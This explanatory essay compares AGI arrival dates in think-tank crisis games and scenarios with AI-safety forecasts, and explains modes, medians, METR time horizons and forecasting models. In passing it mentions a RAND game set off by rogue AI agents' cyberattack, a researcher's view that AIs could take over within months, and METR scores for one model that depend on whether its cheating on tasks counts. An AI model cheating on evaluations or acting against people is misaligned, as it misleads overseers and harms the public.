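# AGI arrival dates in national-security think-tank scenarios and in AI-safety forecasts

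## What does it mean to give AGI an arrival date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all intellectual tasks. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but many people have named a year, and governments, companies and researchers have started to plan around those dates. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems under human control, often name years in the near future. National-security think tanks write about AGI with similar urgency, but they mostly leave the year out or choose one as the setting for an exercise in which officials act out a crisis.

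The dates differ partly because people disagree about when AGI will arrive. But a year given for AGI can be either a sincere belief or an assumption made for a scenario, and even someone who offers a year sincerely may think AGI will probably arrive later.

Two related terms appear alongside AGI. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and on power is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Definitions of all three terms vary between authors. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, loosely ties transformative AI to a system that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This test could easily give a different year from the Industrial Revolution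 comparison.

Ord uses an analogy to show how a term like AGI can be both vague and useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a hiking route, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who see the cloud from the valley can sensibly pack ropes for the part with no visibility, but once the mist begins to thicken, they cannot say at which step they entered the cloud. Ord thinks we are already in the period where it is unclear whether AGI has arrived. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing frontier models should count as AGI, and although Ord sets the bar higher, he grants that the matter is debatable. An arrival date is therefore imprecise in a way that no amount of foresight would fix, and two people who watched the same events could still disagree about the year.

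### Who writes about the date, and for whom

The security work draws on scenario planning, the technique of planning around imagined futures, which most accounts trace to Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, according to SRI's *Scenario planning*. In December 2023 RAND began an initiative on AGI, whose central question, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, is how the US government should respond to AGI's potential emergence. The staff of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* have since run hundreds of simulations. In the format that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, ten to sixteen people spend two hours on a crisis, often playing the senior officials who advise the president. They hear a briefing, argue over what to recommend, and then hear a second briefing in which matters have usually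 got worse. Other RAND researchers write sets of scenarios. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) lay out eight futures that differ in how many actors develop AGI and which countries gain from it. In Canada, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a day in March 2025 when about thirty people, including security and intelligence officials, worked through possible futures for AI. All of this work is meant for people in or near government who may one day have to make a decision quickly.

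The forecasters try to predict what will happen. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and it states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has continued to revise its probabilities in public. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made a similar case in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Such forecasters also write for officials, but they invite readers to check their predictions later. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were so concrete partly because, if they and their critics both commit themselves in public, people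 can see years later who was right.

The two camps overlap. Pavel and colleagues cite both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* as earlier scenarios for AGI, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota list *AI 2027* as an example of a scenario study, alongside work by governments and think tanks. Kokotajlo and colleagues, in turn, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises of their own and compare their project to the US military's gaming of a war over Taiwan. One of them, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Both camps write stories and run games, but they differ in which claims they are prepared to be held accountable for.

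### Forecast dates and stipulated dates

Planners ordinarily use "scenario" to mean a plausible and internally consistent account of how the future might go, given some assumptions about what drives it. EFRAG, a European body that drafts reporting standards, adds in its glossary definition, *Scenario*, that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Planners often repeat this point. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for policymakers from the British Government Office for Science, places any estimate of likelihood outside its scope. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside for a while what is most likely and to ask of each future, "What if they occurred?" Pavel and colleagues went further and chose their futures for the size of the impact, including some they consider improbable.

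This reticence rests on a distinction the British writers draw between risk and deep uncertainty, where people do not even know the range of possible outcomes. They hold that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. A forecaster will reply that an official who spends money on one danger before another has already made a rough judgment of likelihood, and might as well write it down. One real disagreement between the two camps is whether to assign a probability to AGI's arrival at all, and it has little to do with how fast anyone thinks AI is moving.

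A forecast date is a year, range or probability that expresses an author's belief about when something will happen. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A stipulated date is a year that an author writes into a scenario or game so that people can play it, without claiming that it is likely. Smith and colleagues set the opening of their game, a massive cyberattack that turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents, in late 2025 or early 2026.

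A rough way to tell a scenario's date from a forecast's is to ask what follows when the date passes. Early 2026 passed without rogue agents seizing the world's factories, but this doesn't count against RAND, because its scenario wasn't a prediction. If people still do most white-collar work when 2028 begins, that will count against the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. How much depends on the probability each of them gave to AGI arriving by then. Someone who said 35% will look better than someone who said 65%, but neither will be refuted, since both allowed for this outcome.

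*AI 2027* falls on both sides of the distinction. It is a scenario that tells a single story, but its dates were also meant as forecasts, with a small amount of stipulation mixed in. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story in its final style, explained at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the year by which Kokotajlo gave the story's central event even odds had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story at 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and also because moving everything "would be annoying".

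The date in a detailed scenario may be much more believable than the scenario itself. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that a specific story can be worth telling even if it is unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. An author can therefore think each step likely and still expect the story as a whole not to happen, so rejecting the plot is not enough reason to reject the year.

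### Mode, median and the long tail

Most of the confusion about dates given as sincere predictions comes from reducing a range of probabilities to one number. A hypothetical forecaster might write down, in January 2026, the chance that AGI arrives in each coming year.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
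| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 13% | 41% |
| 2029 | 10% | 51% |
| 2030 | 7% | 58% |
| 2031 | 5% | 63% |
| 2032 | 4% | 67% |
| 2033 | 3% | 70% |
| 2034 | 3% | 73% |
| 2035 | 2% | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The right-hand column is a running total that gives the probability of AGI arriving by a given year. The median is the year in which that total passes 50%, here 2029. The last row is the long tail. Forecasts of this kind nearly always have one, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive at any later time. The tail makes the median later than the mode. It would make an average later still, and if some of the last 25% stands for "never", no average exists.

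Two journalists could summarize this table differently without disagreeing about the forecast. One might write that the forecaster's date for AGI is 2027, and the other that she thinks AGI probably won't arrive by the end of 2027. Both would be correct. The most likely single year is 2027, but its probability is only 18%, and even counting 2026, there is a 72% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

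In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group complains that several newspapers compared its old mode with its new medians. The same comparison in the table above would show a two-year delay even though the forecaster had changed nothing. Kokotajlo's group, however, had moved its dates somewhat later by then, and it admits that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

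The invented forecaster's median will also change as time passes without AGI. Suppose 2027 ends without it and she has learned nothing else relevant. She removes the first two rows and rescales the remaining 72% to total 100%, which puts her new median early in 2032. Critics would surely call this three-year slip a retreat, but it follows from what she wrote in January 2026. To tell whether a forecaster has changed her mind, one has to compare her new curve with the rescaled old one, not just compare the two headline years.

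Even the most likely arrival time depends on the periods being compared, such as years or presidential terms. Ord examines a forecast that Kokotajlo had published by early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (Kokotajlo has since moved the forecast earlier.) It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by that point, and its median was 2030. When Ord divided the same forecast by presidential term, the current term had a 28% chance, even though it contains the peak year, and the next term had 35%.

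Ord thinks no single number can summarize a curve like this, and that a policymaker who finally understood it would say the forecaster has no idea when AGI will come. As he concedes, this undersells the forecast. Someone with no idea would hardly put more than a quarter of the probability on the next three years, and a one-in-four chance of something so large is enough for a government to act on. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a better summary, which is to quote two points on the curve instead of the median alone. For the invented forecaster, AGI would be unlikely (28%) by the end of 2027 and probable (75%) by the end of 2035. This is harder to fit in a headline than a single date, but readers could not mistake it for a promise that AGI will arrive in 2027.

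Officials need some view of when AGI will arrive, even if no one gives them a date. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND game, in which the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they understood AGI to be. So it matters which years forecasters name, how far those years have moved and what evidence supports them. It also matters why RAND's scenario writers name no year while its game designers set their crises in the near future, and which security studies do give a range. How much of the gap between the forecasts and the security studies, if any, would a shared definition of AGI close? Does security work that names no date set out different actions for early and late arrival, or have its writers declined to commit themselves? The answer affects what anyone gains or loses by naming a year, and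 what evidence could bring the two sets of dates together.

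## What years do AI-safety forecasts name, and how have they moved?

*Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made 2027 a fixture of the AGI debate. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by then. The phrase doesn't specify a probability and could describe a 25% chance or a 60% one. He was less guarded about what would come next, expecting such models to speed up AI research enormously, with superintelligence following by the end of the decade.

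Elsewhere in the essay he comes closer to saying that his estimate is a mode, the single most likely year. He allows that people can reasonably disagree about the median, since nobody knows how hard AGI will be to build. But he thinks everyone's mode should fall in the late 2020s, because companies are scaling up their computing quickly and can keep doing so for only a few more years.

### Ten months in 2027

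In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a similar scenario with milestones dated to the month. In it, a fictional American company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, meaning an AI that does the work of the best human programmers faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By September the company has an AI that is better than the best human AI researchers, and by December it has superintelligence. The milestones fall close together because each AI helps to build the next. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe the scenario as going from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027.

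In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's opening page saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's median was 2028, only a year later. But the AI Futures Project has since published a history of its members' estimates, which puts Lifland's April 2025 median for AGI at 2031, a four-year gap that "somewhat longer" understates. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than many authors set.

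Lifland's team built two versions of a forecasting model, which gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might rest on confused thinking, use a poor framework or leave out something important. At the launch, Scott Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that he and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested they treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least as fast as *AI 2027* describes.

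### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Both men pushed their dates later over the rest of 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025. It had moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July, after the team corrected errors in its model and evidence emerged that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He moved it again in November, to 2035.

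The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on 31 December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The group's main milestone became the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

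Lifland's own date for coding automation slipped by only about two years, while the model's slipped by three to five, because he had already added time of his own in April. He placed the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the new model's result with his settings, and AGI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's step from one to the other was too slow. A single forecaster can therefore have a model output, a mode and a median for each milestone.

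Even after this slip, the group's dates were earlier than those of most academics. In comparing its approach with others, the AI Futures Project cited a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Prediction platforms gave even odds of AGI by 2030. The boldest people in the industry, at Anthropic and OpenAI, were talking about 2027 and 2028.

After moving later for about a year, the forecasts moved earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033. They changed their forecasts mainly because, over the previous few months, AI had improved at long coding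 tasks faster than they had expected.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a smaller change in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they said their timelines had become slightly shorter, and the medians for coding automation moved by only about half a year. This time they also published the early and late ends of each forecast, and Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of the Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
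|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In the August post, the group also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as the technology allows. It had previously been unclear about whether it was forecasting this or what would actually happen, including any government action to slow AI down. All its forecasts since then have carried the same assumption, so a reader who expects governments or companies to step in should expect later dates than the group gives.

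### November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasts moved sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues' "Q3.5" update, published on 10 November, centres on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. By November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount.

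This was a much bigger move for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. In August, Lifland had given even odds that AI would automate *coding* by January 2030, and AI that replaces the best researchers should take longer. To think such AI likely in 2027, he must have shortened his median timeline by at least two years in twelve weeks.

The largest single cause was a report from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors,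 but thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The same update gives a 35–65% chance that AGI arrives before 2028. That range is the spread among its authors, not a margin of error around 50%. They agree that the automated researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but because the range straddles 50%, they disagree about whether AGI is more likely than not to follow by the end of that year.

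In the same month, Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the change for Defense One, an American outlet for people who work in defence, under a headline that superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year". Such headlines give the early end of a forecast, and Sentinel's own date was a year later.

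*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several more revisions. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with the direction of these changes but not always with their size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised to reach the end of 2028 without something close to one, unless people act to slow things down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

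The table lists the main dates in order of publication. Where a milestone has two or more years, the last column shows whose they are.

| Published | Source | Milestone | Year named | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | AI does an AI researcher's work | 2027 | "Strikingly plausible", with no probability |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superhuman coder, then superintelligence | March to December 2027 | A story set in the authors' modal year |
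| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | AGI | 2028; 2031 | Medians (Kokotajlo; Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AI Futures Project | AGI | December 2030; January 2035 | Medians (Kokotajlo; Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028; mid-2030 (before: late 2029; early 2032) | Medians (Kokotajlo; Lifland) |
| July 2026 | *AI 2040* | Superintelligence | 2040 | A delay the authors recommend |
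| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder | November 2027; January 2029; January 2030 | Medians (Kokotajlo; Halstead; Lifland), if nobody slows AI down |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | More likely than not, according to every author, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AGI | Before 2028 | 35–65%, depending on the author |
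| November 2026 | Croxton, on Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (before: 2031) | Forecast date |

### The 2040 in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, does not belong with the other entries in the table. It came out in July 2026 from much of the team that wrote *AI 2027*. The group's forecasts were getting earlier at the time, although a reader who saw only the two titles would think they had moved back by thirteen years.

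*AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, companies publish their AI research so that each country can see what the others are doing, and humanity holds off building superintelligence until 2040. It presents the plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", so 2040 is a date to aim for.

The year 2029, by contrast, is a stipulated date, much like the opening date of a RAND crisis game. The authors say they are unsure how much time is left and would like something like the plan to begin soon, but that a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. Their actual forecast is that AI companies will probably succeed in building smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, or between about 2027 and 2036. The only part of the story they count as prediction is what would follow *if* governments adopted the plan.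 Critics can therefore fairly attack their account of how the deal would work out, but can't fault them if there is no deal in 2029.

The November update suggests that the stipulated year, 2029, may be too late. In the scenario, the agreement comes only just in time. But if AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, a 2029 agreement comes about two years after the moment the authors most want to prepare for. Lifland and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, and now call for the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, with an international agreement to follow.

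Their advice also affects how anyone can check their forecast. If companies agree early in 2027 on a long pause and no superhuman AI researcher appears that year, the forecast will not have failed, because it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is sensible, but people could later argue about whether a half-hearted slowdown was "substantial".

### How firm are the dates?

Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved steadily earlier for several years, from about 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. He explains that he initially discounted early dates because people who believe in them are more likely to be drawn to AI safety. Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, but a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster has been updating too slowly. If she can foresee that next year's evidence will make her more confident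 of early AGI, she should be more confident already. Mowshowitz thinks people should have made many of the November 2026 revisions months earlier.

Since April 2025 the group's dates have moved later and then earlier. This is less suspicious than steady drift, and it's hard to reconcile with the idea that the forecasters only ever find reasons to say AGI is close. The size of the swings is more worrying. In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about two and a half years away, and a year later it was nearly five years away. Some of that shift is automatic when a year passes without AGI. But the hypothetical forecaster described earlier would move her median by only about a year if 2026 passed uneventfully, and Kokotajlo's moved by more than three. Most of the shift must have been a real change of mind, which he has since reversed. He is the most bullish author, which suggests his probability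 is near the top of November's 35–65% range. If so, his median for AGI is back in 2027, where it was in January 2025.

In 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by more than the time that passed, but his forecasts look steadier over a longer period. The AI Futures Project infers that his median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave even odds of passing a "point of no return" by 2030, which is not quite the same thing as AGI. Every median he has recorded since then has fallen between 2027 and the end of 2030, so the time remaining until his forecast date has shrunk over the six years as a whole.

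The August forecasts suggest that the early end of a forecast deserves more trust than the rest. All three forecasters gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027. Their medians were more than two years apart, even though they shared a model, and the years by which they were 90% confident it would arrive ranged from 2030 to 2070. An official would have got much the same answer from each of them about whether to take the next year seriously, but very different answers about when it would be safe to stop worrying.

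In November the authors' dates moved much closer together, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they had all read the same METR report, which had also prompted many of the revisions that Mowshowitz describes. Revisions prompted by one report don't count as separate pieces of evidence. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A figure near the bottom of that range would presumably make at least some of the dates later again.

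Dates like these may also keep moving even if everyone forecasts well because, as Mowshowitz points out, when progress is exponential, a small difference in how quickly it accelerates can dramatically change when something happens. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

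## What evidence do AI-safety forecasters give for their dates?

For almost every forecast above, the forecaster takes a measure of AI that has grown steadily, extends it into the future, and picks the level at which AI would be good enough to count as a coder, a researcher or an AGI. Critics question the measurements, but the dates depend even more on the shape of the extended curve and the level the forecaster picks.

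### Orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because models have improved fairly predictably whenever companies multiplied the resources behind them. He estimates that the computing power used for training grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He estimates that better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing, added another one or two. Together, these amount to 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of growth in "effective compute", the computing power that the old methods would have needed to match the new results. In his comparison, that growth took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

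He then extends both trends to the end of 2027. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly tripling annually. Four more years at that rate would together add four orders of magnitude. Because companies were planning enormous data centres, his best guess is closer to five, within a range of three to six. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000, enough to repeat a three-month training run in little more than a minute.

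Aschenbrenner does not quantify the last factor in his forecast, which he calls "unhobbling". He thought chatbots were performing below their real ability because they lacked tools, long memories and time to think, and that fixing this would turn them into agents that work more like a remote colleague. With that and another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he thinks an automated AI researcher by 2027 is plausible.

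The conversion from orders of magnitude to ability is doubtful. The comparison with schoolchildren is only an impression, and the calculation doesn't show that another jump of the same size would produce an AI researcher rather than something somewhat less capable. The inputs might also run out. Aschenbrenner discusses the risk that companies will exhaust the useful text on the internet, though he expects them to find a way around it.

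OpenAI has since released figures that bear on Aschenbrenner's count. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 hardly improved on GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to models that reason before they answer. At OpenAI, then, the part of the sum that Aschenbrenner could count seems to have grown much less than he projected, and most of the progress seems to have come from the part he left without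 a number. This counts against his arithmetic, though chatbots did turn into agents much as he expected.

### METR's time horizons

Time horizon is a better unit for forecasters than the school year. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizons are measured. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the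 task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

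Horizons have grown exponentially, so a single doubling time can summarize the trend. METR's first set of tasks gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and recalculated. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Part of the change came from the new set of tasks rather than from progress in AI. The new set cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The long tasks are also the least certain, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

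Forecasters who extend the trend have to choose which past period to base it on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the fast trend will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow very quickly only while it is a small part of the budget.

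That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative because METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR soon warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success.

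In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

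### Eight doublings

The forecast date depends heavily on the curve. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 8 hours, a working day, and a forecaster thinks a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would be enough to automate coding. That is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings.

| Assumed doubling time (illustrative) | Time from 8 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 7 months each | 56 months |
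| 4 months for the first, each later one 10% longer | about 46 months |
| 4 months each | 32 months |
| 4 months for the first, each later one 10% shorter | about 23 months |

Forecasts with the same starting point and finish give dates nearly three years apart, depending on the assumed doubling times. Past data can help forecasters choose between a 7-month and a 4-month doubling time, but they are much less useful for predicting whether future doublings will get shorter or longer.

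The shrinking doubling times (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on) add up to no more than 40 months, however many doublings there are. On this curve, the horizon therefore becomes infinite within 40 months, and AI's starting ability hardly matters. An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach 2,000 hours in about 36 months, just 14 months later than one that can already do a day's work.

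The timelines model behind *AI 2027* included a curve of this kind. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous critic titotal, argued that the team had no good theoretical reason for the curve, that it fitted past data badly, and that the results depended on it. The critique also identified mistakes in how the team had built the model. Lifland's team accepted some of these points and corrected the model, which was one reason why, in July, Lifland moved his own date later. But the team still assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. They reasoned that an AI able to do anything a person can do, at any length, would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards before AGI. They also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

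That defence shows that the curve should bend eventually, but not that it is bending now or by 10% per doubling. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Kokotajlo's group has since moved somewhat closer to its critic's position. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues called the strong disagreement about the bend a huge weakness of the method, because different answers can lead to "vastly different predictions".

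### Tidy tasks and messy work

Even a correct forecast of METR's trend might not show when AI could do most jobs, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, and most jobs don't. METR acknowledges this, and also that its human times are those of a newcomer to a project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. In METR's own studies, AI did worse on messier tasks, and scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reported that maintainers of real software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

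The November update included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so coding and mathematics may have advanced further than other skills. One of four measures that Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration, and it was a coding test with unusual rules that AI companies had not been training for.

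In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's performance in their own research. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. For the horizons in *AI 2027*, the ratios are above 110.

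A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At four months each, real work would run about 20 months behind the benchmark, which would delay a 2027 date only to 2029. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, no fixed correction will be enough. However, four months is a short period, and OpenAI's other figures are more favorable to the forecasters. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Staff may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

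### The AI Futures Model

Extrapolating time horizons by date ignores the causes of their growth, which could strengthen or weaken. The *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the earlier work of Kokotajlo's group at the end of 2025, therefore relates time horizons to effective compute. The forecaster first chooses the time horizon at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder. The model then uses the relationship between horizon and effective compute in past AIs to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires, and projects when a leading company will reach that amount.

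Effective compute grows when companies build data centres and when research makes training more efficient. In the model, research needs programmers' labour, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", or good judgment about which experiments to run. When AI takes over some of the coding, researchers can run more experiments. Training efficiency then improves faster, and better AI arrives sooner and takes over more of the coding. If companies build data centres more slowly, better AI arrives later.

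This loop has limits because research needs more than code. In a hypothetical ten-week project, researchers might spend four weeks writing code and six waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. An AI that wrote the code instantly would cut the project to six weeks, making it about 1.7 times as fast. To go faster, the company would need more chips or better-chosen experiments. The model includes this bottleneck, but the forecasters have to estimate how much it slows research.

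Another danger is counting AI's help twice. If the recent trend is fast partly because AI is already speeding up research, a model that extends the trend and then adds AI's help will give dates that are too early. An approximation in the group's own model would have made a similar error as AI's contribution grew, and Lifland and colleagues replaced it in August. They also began to account for the time needed to train a new model after discovering a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

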